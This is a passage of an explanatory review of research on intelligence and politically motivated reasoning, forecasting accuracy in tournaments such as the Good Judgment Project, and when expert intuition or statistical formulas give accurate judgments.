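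The two explanations predict the same results in Kahan's experiment. *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning* (2020) points out that changing a study's conclusion from one a party likes to one it dislikes usually also turns an expected result into a surprising one. Experiments that attribute the same claim to different parties have a similar problem, because people may have reasons to trust one source more than another.

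Kahan and colleagues' own data hint that expectations matter. A participant with average political views and numeracy was 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed gun bans increasing crime than when they showed bans reducing it. The researchers hadn't predicted this, and suggested that many people of all political views already expected the bans to fail.

*Rethinking the Link Between Cognitive Sophistication and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2021) describes three studies that controlled for what people already believed about the facts. Political identity still affected how people reasoned, but no more among able people than among others. The effect of prior beliefs, however, was fairly consistently stronger among able people. Yu and Opfer found something similar in an unplanned analysis, even for the skin cream. Their analysis adds little, though, because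 participants read the skin-cream data correctly 61% of the time when it contradicted their prior attitude and only 37% when it agreed, which neither explanation predicts.

It is also possible to compare people's changes of mind with an ideal. In *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. After each one, they saw the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", knowing that this signal was right two times out of three, and later they rated the statements again. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the correct second rating. Someone who starts at 60% and sees "TRUE" should move to

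(0.6 × 2/3) / (0.6 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 1/3) = 75%

People with higher Cognitive Reflection Test scores ended up closer to the correct rating. The rank correlation between test scores and distance from the correct rating was −0.20, so, ignoring ties, the higher scorer of two random people was closer about 60% of the time. On a second, ratio-based measure, the link was weaker and not statistically significant.

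High scorers moved more than low scorers after signals that favoured their party, and less after signals that didn't. Although this looks like bias, high scorers were closer to the ideal in both cases, because low scorers underreacted to welcome signals and overreacted to unwelcome ones. But a one-word signal gives a clever person little to argue with, so the results might be different with a long article full of disputable claims.

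Motivated reasoning does seem to exist. *The Fake News Effect* (2020) used an experiment designed to separate it from ordinary belief updating and found that politics distorted how people judged news about crime, immigration and income mobility. It remains doubtful whether ability makes it worse. *From political to democratic sophistication* (2025) still describes politically sophisticated people as especially prone to it. But these people are also likely to have the firmest prior beliefs, and *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) concludes that researchers still lack a clear way to tell whether a biased judgment comes from motivated reasoning or something else.

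### Beliefs about science

On most scientific questions, even controversial ones, people with higher ability tend to hold more accurate beliefs. McPhetres, Bago and Pennycook looked at a range of issues that supposedly divide the parties and found very little partisan disagreement on most of them. They also found that people who reasoned better were generally more likely to hold pro-science beliefs.

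Climate change is the main exception. *Pro-Science Beliefs* (2025) describes research in which more reflective liberals were more likely to believe in the risks of climate change, while more reflective conservatives were less likely to agree with the scientific consensus. If that consensus is right, greater ability was associated with less accurate beliefs among conservatives. This is the best evidence for the claim that ability can make people less accurate, but the research compared different people at one time. Reflective conservatives may also read more conservative commentary, for example, and that could explain their beliefs.

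Of the three effects, the evidence best supports the one in which ability improves accuracy whether the correct answer is welcome or unwelcome. In the experiment by Stagnaro and colleagues, ability helped equally in both cases, so the gap didn't widen. On the few issues where surveys do find a wider gap, a person's politics can predict their answer better than their ability does. This is especially concerning when nearly all the experts on a subject share the same politics.

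## Intelligence and the accuracy of forecasts

People who score higher on intelligence tests tend to make more accurate forecasts. The correlation ranges from about 0.2 in tournaments on world politics to about 0.7 in recent experiments with a long series of tests. Most of this difference probably comes from who took part and what they had to forecast.

### The Good Judgment Project

The best-known figures come from the first two years of the IARPA tournament (2011 to 2013). Mellers and colleagues analysed how well 743 members of the Good Judgment Project did on 199 questions. IARPA chose the questions, which included whether North Korea would test a nuclear device and whether Moody's would downgrade Greek government debt. Questions stayed open for an average of 109 days, and participants could change their forecasts at any time before a question closed.

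The participants differed from the general public. The project recruited them through professional societies, research centres, alumni associations and science blogs, and required at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 8.56 out of 12 on a short version of Raven's matrices, compared with 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. Their scores on the Cognitive Reflection Test were almost the same as MIT students' scores. The analysis also excluded anyone who dropped out after the first year or made fewer than 30 forecasts.

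Some of these forecasters were consistently more accurate than others. After the first 25 questions closed, the researchers picked out the 100 most and 100 least accurate forecasters. Over the rest of the tournament, the two groups' scores differed by more than half a standard deviation on average. People who did well on questions about one region also tended to do well on questions about others. If accuracy had been mostly luck, neither pattern would have appeared.

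The table shows how various traits, conditions and habits correlated with Brier scores. Negative numbers mean greater accuracy.

| | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|
| Raven's matrices | −0.23 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | −0.15 |
| Numeracy | −0.09 |
| Political knowledge (two tests) | −0.18 and −0.20 |
| Active open-mindedness | −0.10 |
| Training in probability | −0.17 |
| Working in a team | −0.30 |
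| Time spent before forecasting | −0.30 |
| Number of forecasts per question | −0.49 |

The person with the higher matrix score was the better forecaster in 57% of pairs, by Dunlap's formula. The figure for numeracy is not very informative, because the items were so easy. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure active open-mindedness, a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own beliefs. Two other measures of open-mindedness had no significant link with accuracy.

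Mellers and colleagues then used regressions to see what each factor added to the others. After accounting for training and teamwork, they found that intelligence and political knowledge still predicted accuracy, but open-mindedness no longer clearly did. They also calculated multiple correlations, which measure how well the best weighted combination of several factors predicts accuracy. The multiple correlation was 0.31 for intelligence, knowledge and open-mindedness together, 0.34 for training and teamwork, 0.54 for how often people updated their forecasts and how long they deliberated, and 0.64 for everything combined. These figures would be somewhat lower for a new group of forecasters, because the researchers chose the weights to fit this one.

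### Effort and practice

More intelligent forecasters updated their forecasts more often. Mellers and colleagues used a path model, a set of linked regressions, to separate the direct effect of intelligence from its effect through updating. Updating accounted for about a third of the link between intelligence and accuracy.

But updating can improve a forecaster's score even if they have no special skill. Forecasting usually gets easier as the deadline approaches, so a person who returns to a question has more late, easy forecasts in their average. When the researchers scored only people's first forecasts, the effect of updating disappeared, as they had expected, while the other associations remained strong. The link with intelligence therefore can't be explained only by intelligent people updating more often.

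Intelligence also seemed to matter less as the tournament went on. Matrix scores had a correlation of −0.22 with Brier scores on the first 50 questions to close, but only −0.10 on the last 50. For two forecasters picked at random, the chance that the one with the higher matrix score was more accurate fell from 57% to 53%. The researchers found a similar fall when they compared the first and last 30 or 40 questions.

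One explanation is that practice makes up for some differences in ability. Participants saw their Brier scores whenever a question closed, so they could learn from their mistakes. Teams may have had a similar effect, since members shared news articles and explained their reasoning, so a less able member could borrow a better argument. However, the later questions were also different, and if they depended more on chance or specialist knowledge, the correlation would have fallen even if nobody had improved.

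### Timing and teamwork

The researchers assigned people to training and teams at random, which normally makes it easier to identify cause and effect. Trained participants learned, for example, to start a forecast from how often similar events had happened before. If half the participants worked in teams, a correlation of 0.30 would mean a randomly chosen team member beat a randomly chosen solo forecaster about 67% of the time.

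Later analyses have cast doubt on these effects. In *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* (2024), Hauenstein and colleagues statistically controlled for features of the tournament that could affect scores without reflecting ability, and the benefits of training and teamwork shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed. The criticism, as Mellers describes it in *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, is that participants could choose which questions to answer and when, so some may have looked more accurate than they were. Scoring people against others who answered the same question accounts for which questions they chose, but not for when they answered.

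Suppose a question stays open for 100 days and the event happens. Ann says 60% for the first 50 days and 90% for the rest. Ben waits until five days remain and says 95%. If each person's score is the average over the days on which they had a forecast, Ben gets a better score (0.005) than Ann (0.17), although Ann gave useful information months before he did.

Schuler, Murmann and colleagues (2025), in *Individual foresight*, recommend a time-weighted score instead:

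Time-weighted Brier score = Σₜ t × Bₜ / Σₜ t

Here Bₜ is the Brier score on day t. Before someone makes a forecast, they get the score for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers, which is 0.5 for a two-outcome question. Later days count for more because forecasting should be easier by then. Ann's score is now about 0.10 and Ben's is about 0.45.

Schuler and colleagues applied several scoring rules to data from all four years of the Good Judgment Project, covering 9,694 forecasters and 498 questions. Training and teamwork slightly improved the ordinary Brier score but did not clearly improve any of the scores that took timing into account. Training and teamwork may therefore have helped people make accurate forecasts but not make them early.

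The same analysis appears to show that personal traits hardly matter. Apart from the size of people's updates, traits had coefficients between −0.06 and 0.05, or no significant effect. However, these coefficients describe scores on single questions, which depend heavily on luck. Mellers and colleagues' measure of accuracy averaged an average of 121 questions per person and had a reliability of 0.88, where 1 would mean no random error. By the standard formula for how reliability changes with the length of a test, a single question would have a reliability of only about 0.06. The correlation with matrix scores would then fall from 0.23 to

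0.23 × √(0.057/0.88) ≈ 0.06

The two results are compatible because intelligence barely predicts who will do better on one question about North Korea but modestly predicts who will do better over a hundred questions.

### Test scores and track records

IARPA ran another tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, to find good ways to combine human forecasts with computer models. In *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021) analysed data from two seasons. The 2018 forecasters were unpaid volunteers, like most people who enter tournaments. The 2019 forecasters were paid workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and only 11% of them had a bachelor's degree.

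The researchers measured accuracy in three ways, so the table gives a range for each test. Positive correlations here mean greater accuracy.

| | 2018 volunteers | 2019 paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | 326 | 547 |
| Questions | 188 | 398 |
| Completing number series | 0.15 to 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | 0.15 to 0.16 | 0.23 to 0.28 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.20 to 0.22 | not used |
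| Matrix reasoning | 0.10 to 0.15 | not used |
| Political knowledge | 0.09 to 0.11 | 0.10 to 0.11 |

The 2018 results are close to those of the Good Judgment Project, although this time the cognitive reflection test predicted accuracy better than the matrices did. Education was the strongest predictor among the volunteers, but it made no real difference among the paid workers, perhaps because so few of them had degrees.

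Himmelstein and colleagues predicted people's accuracy on later questions from their test results, background and record so far. In both seasons, past performance explained more than the tests did after only 20 questions. In 2018, the number of forecasts people had made was at first more informative than their accuracy. Past accuracy became the best single predictor after about 40 questions.

The clearest comparison used the last 64 questions of 2018, which the researchers had kept out of their calculations. Across 202 forecasters, accuracy predicted from test scores and other personal traits had a correlation of 0.22 with actual accuracy on those questions. Accuracy predicted from the best measure of past performance had a correlation of 0.41, and using both gave 0.39, so test scores added nothing once a good track record was available. A simpler measure of past performance, which ignored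 how close to the deadline people made their forecasts, gave a correlation of only 0.28.

Track records predict accuracy better than intelligence tests because they reflect everything that makes someone accurate, including knowledge, effort and good habits, while an intelligence test measures only part of it. But the volunteers' accuracy on the first half of the questions correlated at only 0.36 to 0.40 with their accuracy on the second half, so no test could have predicted their future accuracy very well. The correlation was higher among the paid workers, at 0.54 to 0.66.

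Tests are still useful at the start of a tournament, when nobody has a track record. They also worked well for weighting forecasts in an average. On the 2018 test questions, a plain average of everyone's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.271. Giving more weight to people predicted to be more skilled improved this to 0.239 when the skill predictions used only personal traits, and to 0.238 when they used only the best measure of past performance. Telling good forecasters from bad ones seems to have mattered more than measuring the differences precisely.

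### Tests designed to find good forecasters

Researchers have since tried to build better tests for this purpose. Merkle and colleagues collected 20 scores from each participant. Besides matrices, vocabulary and numeracy, the tests covered skills such as reading graphs and updating a probability on new evidence. One measured denominator neglect, the mistake of judging a lottery by its number of winning tickets and ignoring the total. People who make this mistake might prefer a draw with 9 winning tickets in 100 to one with 1 in 10, although the first gives them a lower chance of winning.

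In their first study, 170 people recruited through Facebook answered 15 forecasting questions. The average of their 20 test scores correlated at −0.70 with forecasting error. A statistical model that gave more weight to informative tests produced almost the same correlation, −0.71. About eight months later, 1,194 people took the same tests and answered 36 questions. The correlation was about −0.67, even when the researchers scored the tests with the weights from the first study.

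At this level, the person with the higher test score would be the better forecaster in nearly three out of four pairs. But the full set of tests took about 103 minutes. Merkle and colleagues therefore looked for a shorter version, using the idea that a test tells you most about someone when you can't already guess how they will do. In the simple two-parameter model for knowledge questions, the information that a question gives about ability is

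I(θ) = a² × P × (1 − P)

where P is the chance that someone of ability θ answers correctly and a is the question's discrimination. The information is greatest when P is 50%. At 95%, it's only about a fifth as much. An adaptive test uses this to choose each question in the light of the previous answers, so that strong candidates don't waste time on easy questions.

Merkle and colleagues extended the method to choose whole tests. Everyone would start with the denominator neglect test, which was very informative and took only two or three minutes. The computer would then estimate the person's ability, choose the most informative remaining test and repeat. Ranking tests by information per minute favoured short ones such as the Cognitive Reflection Test over Raven's matrices, which took 11 minutes.

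Most of the predictive power came from a small part of the battery. In the first study, a 17-minute selection of tests correlated at −0.61 with forecasting error, and a 38-minute selection at −0.67. Adapting the order to each person made little difference because most people would have received the tests in much the same order. A fixed list of good, short tests might therefore work almost as well.

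Cognitive tests alone leave much of the variation in forecasting accuracy unexplained. A correlation of 0.67, when squared, means that a measure accounts for about 45% of the variation. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, from the same research project, describes a one-hour test that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions and accounts for 75% of the differences in forecasters' accuracy. In an earlier version, the whole test explained just over 60% of the variation and the cognitive tasks explained about 40%. These figures aren't strictly comparable, since the versions and statistical methods may differ, but they suggest that a substantial part of forecasting skill shows up only when people make forecasts.

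Adding real questions means waiting for the answers, often for a month or more. The questions also need a common scale. In *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*, Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues divide each error by how much the quantity has varied in the past. Missing a price that hardly ever moves then counts for more than missing a volatile one by the same amount.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* reports that sensitivity to base rates and skill at updating probabilities predicted accuracy even after accounting for traditional measures of intelligence. This makes sense, because forecasters need to know how often similar events happen and how far the latest news should change that figure. The test is less effective at identifying the very best forecasters. A third of superforecasters, people chosen for their top tournament records, scored at or below the 75th percentile.

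### Why one study finds 0.2 and another 0.7

Part of the gap comes from random error in the tournament's measurements. If someone took a different set of matrices on another day, they would get a somewhat different score. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. In the Good Judgment Project, these were 0.71 for the matrices and 0.88 for forecasting accuracy, so the corrected correlation is

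0.23 / √(0.71 × 0.88) ≈ 0.29

This estimates how closely the underlying abilities are related. The right figure for picking forecasters with the actual matrix test is still 0.23.

Selection also reduced the correlation. The participants were all graduates and mostly good at abstract puzzles, and it's hard to detect an advantage of high scorers over low scorers when there are hardly any low scorers. If scores in the general population are u times as spread out as among the participants, a standard correction gives

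r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With r = 0.29 and u = 1.5, the result is about 0.41. The ratio of 1.5 is an assumption. A ratio of 1.2 would give 0.34, and a ratio of 2 would give 0.52. The formula also assumes that an extra point on the test goes with the same gain in forecasting accuracy for low scorers as for high scorers.

Some signs suggest that selection mattered. Number-series scores correlated much more strongly with accuracy among the mostly non-graduate workers of 2019 than among the volunteers of 2018. In the Good Judgment Project, matrix scores correlated at only 0.05 and 0.08 with the two tests of political knowledge, although fluid intelligence and knowledge are usually quite strongly correlated. People with modest reasoning ability may have joined a two-year forecasting tournament only if they were unusually interested in politics.

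Raising the figure from 0.41 to 0.7 requires something else. One candidate is the larger number of tests. Averaging many tests cancels out some of the random error in each, and the average also covers more of the skills that forecasting needs. If k tests have an average correlation of r̄ with each other, averaging them multiplies the typical test's correlation with accuracy by

√k / √(1 + (k − 1)r̄)

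The 20 scores in Merkle and colleagues' first study had an average correlation of about 0.33 with each other, so their average should have correlated with accuracy about 1.65 times as strongly as a typical single score did. For the average to reach a correlation of 0.70, a typical single test must have had a correlation with accuracy of about 0.42.

That is a big improvement, but the number of tests can't be the whole explanation, because a typical single test in this study was almost twice as predictive as the matrices were in the Good Judgment Project, before any correction for random error. A denominator neglect test, which takes a few minutes, had a correlation above 0.5.

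The forecasting questions were also very different. Participants predicted numbers that change over time, such as the annual rise in American food prices in May 2024, and gave quantiles instead of the probability of an event. A quantile is a value that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below. For example, someone might say that food inflation had a 50% chance of being under 2%. Answering well requires judging how far a trend will continue and expressing uncertainty in numbers, much as some of the cognitive tests do.

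Some people in the project gave quantiles in an impossible order, which suggests that they hadn't understood the task. Such answers can produce very large errors, and an intelligence test is likely to identify the people who give them. This would also explain why Merkle and colleagues' tests generally gave more information about less able people than about more able ones. The high correlation may therefore largely reflect differences between poor and competent forecasters, rather than between competent and excellent ones.

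Tournament forecasters also had more ways to make up for lower ability. They could spend weeks reading about a question, revise their forecasts and, in many cases, consult a team. People in Merkle and colleagues' studies answered the forecasting questions as part of a survey.

A correlation of 0.7 between test scores and forecasting accuracy is a reasonable estimate for members of the public who take a long set of relevant tests and then make numerical forecasts in a survey. For graduates who take a single intelligence test and forecast world politics, 0.2 is a much better estimate. No study has varied the participants, tests and questions separately, so how much each contributes to the difference is unknown.

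### Life expectancy and inflation

Studies of more ordinary people making more personal forecasts have also found large differences in accuracy. Dawson (2025), in *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations*, used a survey that asked people over 50 in England to estimate their chances of living to a particular age. Dawson compared their answers with the survival rates for people of the same age and sex in official life tables. The errors of people in the bottom 2.5% for IQ were more than twice as large as those of people in the top 2.5%.

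These groups are at opposite ends of the scale, so a difference of this size is compatible with a modest correlation. Life tables are also an imperfect measure of whether someone's forecast is accurate. Someone with a serious heart condition may be right to expect an early death, but would seem too pessimistic compared with the average for their age. Dawson adjusted for health and lifestyle, which reduces this problem, but people may know things about their own health that a survey doesn't record.

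Dawson also used genetic data to test whether intelligence makes people's estimates more accurate. Illness or poverty in later life could lower someone's test score and distort their expectations, but it can't change the genes they were born with. Dawson found that people with more of the genetic variants associated with intelligence also made better estimates, which is some evidence that intelligence improves accuracy. But this conclusion depends on the variants affecting the estimates only through intelligence, and many of them are also associated with more years of education. Parents who pass on the variants may also provide a home with more books and better advice about health.

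Finnish men take an intelligence test for military service, usually at around age 20. *IQ, Expectations, and Choice* (D'Acunto, Hoang and colleagues, 2023) linked the results to a consumer survey in which some of the same men later said how much they expected prices to rise. Men with above-median scores made forecast errors about half as large as other men's. Differences in education and income didn't explain the gap.

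Because the men took the test first, their later careers can't have affected their scores. But the lower-scoring group was also more likely to give implausible figures, and a few of these can greatly increase a group's average error. If inflation turns out to be 2%, one person who predicts 22% adds as much error as 20 people who are each wrong by one percentage point. So although the high scorers' average error was half that of the low scorers, a typical high scorer wasn't necessarily twice as accurate as a typical low scorer.

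## How expertise produces accurate judgment, and when it does not

Years of practice make people much more accurate in some fields but hardly more accurate in others. Chess masters can find a good move at a glance, while experienced therapists are only slightly better at diagnosis than inexperienced ones. The difference depends mainly on how predictable the subject is and how easily people can learn from their mistakes.

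### Two conditions for skilled judgment

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, gives two conditions for expert intuition to be reliable. The situation must contain cues that regularly go with particular outcomes, and people must have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Kahneman and Klein agreed on these conditions even though they had expected to disagree about how far to trust expert intuition. Kahneman, a psychologist, had spent much of his career studying the mistakes professionals make, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others who make good decisions under pressure.

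On this view, intuition is a form of recognition. Chess masters know an estimated 50,000 to 100,000 patterns of pieces, so they can spot a promising move without calculating every possibility. Nurses in intensive care units for newborns can sometimes tell that a baby has a dangerous infection before blood tests come back positive. Some of these nurses couldn't at first explain to researchers how they did it, but the researchers identified cues by going through particular cases with them. Some of these cues weren't in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.

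People can learn from imperfect cues. Good poker players lose many hands, but better bets win more often in the long run, so players can learn which bets are better. Picking stocks is much harder to learn, because if public information reliably showed that a share was going to rise, investors would already have bought it and pushed up the price.

Feedback can also mislead people. Kahneman and Klein describe an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a patient was about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling the patient's tongue, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

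### Which experts do well

Researchers used to disagree about experts partly because they studied experts in different fields. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) points out that decision researchers had mostly studied fields such as clinical psychology, while cognitive psychologists had studied fields such as physics. Shanteau reviewed the evidence on both and sorted occupations by how well their experienced members performed.

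| Experts did well | Experts did badly |
|---|---|
| Astronomers, physicists, mathematicians | Clinical psychologists, psychiatrists |
| Livestock judges, soil judges, grain inspectors | College admissions officers, personnel selectors |
| Accountants, insurance analysts | Stockbrokers |
| Chess masters, test pilots, photo interpreters | Court judges, intelligence analysts |

Most of the experts on the left of the table deal with things rather than human behaviour. They also tend to see similar cases repeatedly, get feedback, and have objective ways to analyse a problem. The evidence for each occupation came from different studies with different tests, so the table shows a broad pattern, not a ranking.

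An occupation is also too broad a category. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both of Shanteau's lists because they were good at some of their tasks and bad at others. Auditors may judge unpaid bills well but do much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein think most professions are like this, and that this unevenness makes experts overconfident. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will succeed may feel equally able to answer a different question, whether its shares are underpriced.

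Weather forecasters meet both conditions for most of their work. They make similar forecasts every day and soon find out whether they were right. Even the forecasters in Brier's 1950 data, who badly overestimated the chance of rain, could tell wet periods from dry ones. Forecasters do worse with hail than with temperature and ordinary rain.

Psychotherapists get good feedback on some things, such as how a client reacts to a remark. But they may never learn whether the client relapsed two years later, or whether another treatment would have worked better. In a meta-analysis of 43 judgment tasks from various fields, people's judgments correlated with the truth at 0.42 on average, but at only 0.22 in psychology. Stock pickers get quick, clear feedback, but there is almost nothing to learn from it. Kahneman and Klein put long-term political forecasts in the same category as stock picking.

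### The lens model

A formula from psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model separates the reasons for a judge's accuracy. In this model, a judge uses several cues to estimate something else. For example, an admissions officer might use applicants' school grades, test scores and references to predict their results at university.

A researcher then finds two weighted sums of the cues. One is the sum that best predicts the real results, and the other is the sum that best predicts what the officer will say. If accuracy is the correlation between the officer's predictions and the results, then

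accuracy ≈ G × Rₑ × Rₛ

G is the correlation between the two weighted sums, and measures how well the officer's use of the cues matches how much each cue really matters. Rₑ is the correlation between the first sum and the real results, so it measures how predictable the results are from these cues. Rₛ is the correlation between the second sum and the officer's predictions, and measures how consistently the officer follows their policy.

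Results and predictions each have a part that follows from the cues and a remainder that doesn't. If the remainders are unrelated, predictions can match results only through the parts that follow from the cues. G measures how closely those parts agree. Rₑ scales G down according to how much of the results follows from the cues, and Rₛ does the same for the predictions. Accuracy is therefore the product of the three numbers, and it is zero if any of them is zero. For example, knowing a lot about coins doesn't help anyone predict a coin toss, because no cue predicts the result and Rₑ is zero.

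The table compares a judge on a predictable task with one on an unpredictable task.

| | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | Judge's accuracy | Accuracy of a consistent copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictable task | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Unpredictable task | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.22 | 0.32 |

By Dunlap's formula, the first judge would put two randomly chosen cases in the right order 76% of the time and the second 57% of the time. Most of the difference comes from the task, since even with perfect knowledge and consistency, the second judge's accuracy would be only 0.40.

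The last column shows the accuracy of a formula that copies each judge's weights and applies them the same way every time. Rₛ becomes 1, so the accuracy of the second judge's copy is 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The copy uses no information that the judge lacked, but it is 43% more accurate than the judge because fatigue and distraction don't affect it. The first judge's copy is only 11% more accurate than the judge, who was already very consistent. This is one reason simple formulas, even crude ones, often predict better than people.

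In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg tested statistical models of clinicians' judgment. He asked 29 clinicians to judge from personality-test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic, using data on 861 patients whose diagnoses were known. He worked out how much weight each clinician gave to the test's 11 scales, then used those weights to predict the diagnoses in new cases. The models were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they were based on.

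### Typical values

In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth (2007) pooled lens model studies covering 259 tasks and almost 320,000 judgments. The table gives their averages.

| | Tasks | G | Rₑ | Rₛ | Judges' accuracy | Accuracy of consistent copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 259 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.64 |
| Novices | 200 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
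| Experts | 27 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 0.51 |

The experts and novices behind these figures did different tasks, so the figures don't show that experts are worse. Many of the studies were laboratory experiments in which people learned to use two or three invented cues, and the experts' tasks were less predictable on average. After adjusting for such differences, Karelaia and Hogarth found that expertise had no clear effect on accuracy or on G, but experts were more consistent.

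Kahneman and Klein's first condition implies that people learn cues better when the subject is predictable, but the evidence is mixed. Across all tasks, predictability had almost no correlation with G (−0.01) or consistency (0.08). In field studies, which are closer to real work, judges were more consistent on predictable tasks (a correlation of 0.52), but G was not significantly higher. So unpredictability seems to reduce accuracy mostly by limiting how accurate anyone could be, and less by stopping people from learning the cues.

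The data also qualify the second condition. In studies that let people practise, their accuracy rose from 0.41 to 0.59 on average over about 100 trials. But telling people the outcome after each judgment didn't clearly help. Telling them how the cues were related to the outcomes helped more. This makes sense if outcomes depend a lot on luck, because a good judgment will often turn out wrong and a bad one right. *Determinants of linear judgment* (2008), the published version of the analysis, used a slightly different set of 249 tasks and also found that information about the task was the most effective feedback.

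### Clinical and statistical prediction

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl started a long dispute by reviewing about 20 studies that compared professionals' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case, although they used only part of the information the professionals had. Researchers call the professionals' method clinical prediction and the use of formulas statistical (or mechanical) prediction. "Clinical" means that a person weighs the evidence informally, whether or not the subject is medical.

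The best-known later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies, mostly in medicine and clinical psychology.

| Result | Studies |
|---|---|
| Statistical prediction more accurate | 63 |
| No real difference | 65 |
| Clinical prediction more accurate | 8 |

Formulas had some of their largest advantages in predicting university grades, the length of psychiatric hospital stays and whether employees would leave their jobs. The overall pattern held regardless of the professionals' experience. A more recent meta-analysis of 67 studies of mental health practitioners also found statistical methods more accurate, by 13% in the most rigorous comparisons.

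Statistical prediction is therefore a safe choice when a good formula exists, but its advantage is usually modest. Nearly half of Grove and colleagues' studies found no real difference. Kahneman and Klein also point out that these studies haven't shown professionals missing a strong, obvious cue. Formulas do better because they can detect weak cues and use them consistently, although predictions from weak cues are often wrong even with a formula. Formulas also tend to do better when a task is so predictable that the main risk is a lapse of attention, as in running an automatic train at an airport.

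More information doesn't always help the professional. Grove and colleagues found that clinical predictions did relatively worse when the evidence included an interview. Kahneman had a similar experience in the 1950s, when he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army. After interviewing a candidate, he felt sure he knew how well they would do. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate.

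Some of experts' inconsistency is deliberate. CogSci Summaries, a website of cognitive science research summaries, describes evidence that experts use different information in different cases. They also use "configural" rules, in which the importance of one cue depends on another. For example, an admissions officer might care about a high test score only if the applicant also has good grades. Such rules could be right, but the more specific a rule is, the fewer past cases there are to check it against.

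### Experience and accuracy

Experience makes therapists and counsellors slightly more accurate in judging their clients. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (Spengler, White and colleagues, 2009) combined 75 studies of 4,607 clinicians, who diagnosed clients, predicted how they would do or judged their personalities. Clinicians with more training or experience were more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. With a difference of that size, the more experienced of two clinicians would be more accurate about 53% of the time.

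Spengler and colleagues describe this effect of 0.12 as an increase in accuracy of almost 13%, which makes it sound larger. The effect is equivalent to success rates of 53% in one group and 47% in the other, and 53 is about 13% more than 47. The 13% advantage for statistical methods may come from the same kind of conversion.

A follow-up on studies from 1997 to 2010 found an effect of 0.16, so the result is fairly stable. But most such studies compare people who all have some training. In 1988, Lambert and Wertheimer compared people with no clinical experience to people with a lot and found a difference of 1.71 standard deviations. If one person were picked at random from each group, the experienced one would be more accurate nearly nine times out of ten. This is only one study, but it fits the idea that people do most of their learning at the start.

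*Systematic review: the relationship between clinical experience and quality of health care* concludes that doctors who have been in practice longer may be at risk of providing worse care. Only one of the studies it covers (2%) found that performance on every outcome improved with years in practice. One possible reason is that older doctors learned treatments that medicine has since replaced. Quality of care depends on much more than accurate judgment, so the result doesn't show that older doctors are worse at diagnosis.

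Long experience seems more useful when the cues stay the same. *The Scientific Basis and Advantage of Human Experiential Assessment* reports that specialists with longer careers more accurately graded a dried fruit used in Chinese medicine, relying mainly on its size, pulp and colour. However, the results behind this claim concern how reproducible the grades were, so they may show that experience made the specialists more consistent, as in Karelaia and Hogarth's data, rather than more accurate.

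*A Meta-Analysis of Confidence and Judgment Accuracy in Clinical Decision Making* combined 36 studies of 1,485 clinicians and found only a small link between their confidence and their accuracy. Kahneman and Klein think that people know their limits better in jobs with clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes. Weather forecasters and engineers, for example, tend to refuse questions outside their area.

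### Status and accuracy

Colleagues aren't much better at identifying the most accurate expert. In Burgman and colleagues' workshops, reputation was only weakly linked to accuracy, partly because of how people formed their opinions of each other. In two of the workshops, most participants didn't know each other and rated their colleagues after introductions that lasted about a minute. These ratings still closely matched people's ratings of themselves (correlations of 0.68 and 0.85). The participants hadn't seen each other's records of accuracy, so they were mostly judging each other's careers.

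Discussion may bring out knowledge that experts' first answers don't show. In a 13-person workshop on frog ecology, the better-regarded participants at first tended to be slightly less accurate than the others (a correlation of −0.19). After the group had discussed what the questions meant and seen each other's estimates, the better-regarded participants tended to be more accurate than the others (0.47). Burgman and colleagues attribute the change to several of the most experienced participants, who improved a lot. With only 13 participants, it could also have been luck.

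Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average estimate was usually at least as accurate as the best-regarded person's. The comparison favors the group, though, because the individual's answers were given before the discussion and the group's average was taken after it.

Another study, *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, asked 76 people questions about the Great Barrier Reef. Professors and others with doctorates were not clearly more accurate than people without them, and neither age nor previous work as an expert adviser made a clear difference. The 54 people who had published at least one paper or technical report were somewhat better calibrated than the 22 who hadn't. Everyone in these studies was chosen for relevant knowledge, so the studies didn't test whether a professor of ecology knows more about frogs than a member of the public.

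### The case for experts

Experts can be more accurate than novices and still less accurate than a formula. A hospital without a formula for a decision would be right to ask an experienced doctor. Formulas need a measurable outcome, many similar past cases and conditions that don't change much. A fire commander facing an unusual building has none of these. Banks have all three for personal loans, where formulas have largely replaced loan officers and made decisions faster and fairer.

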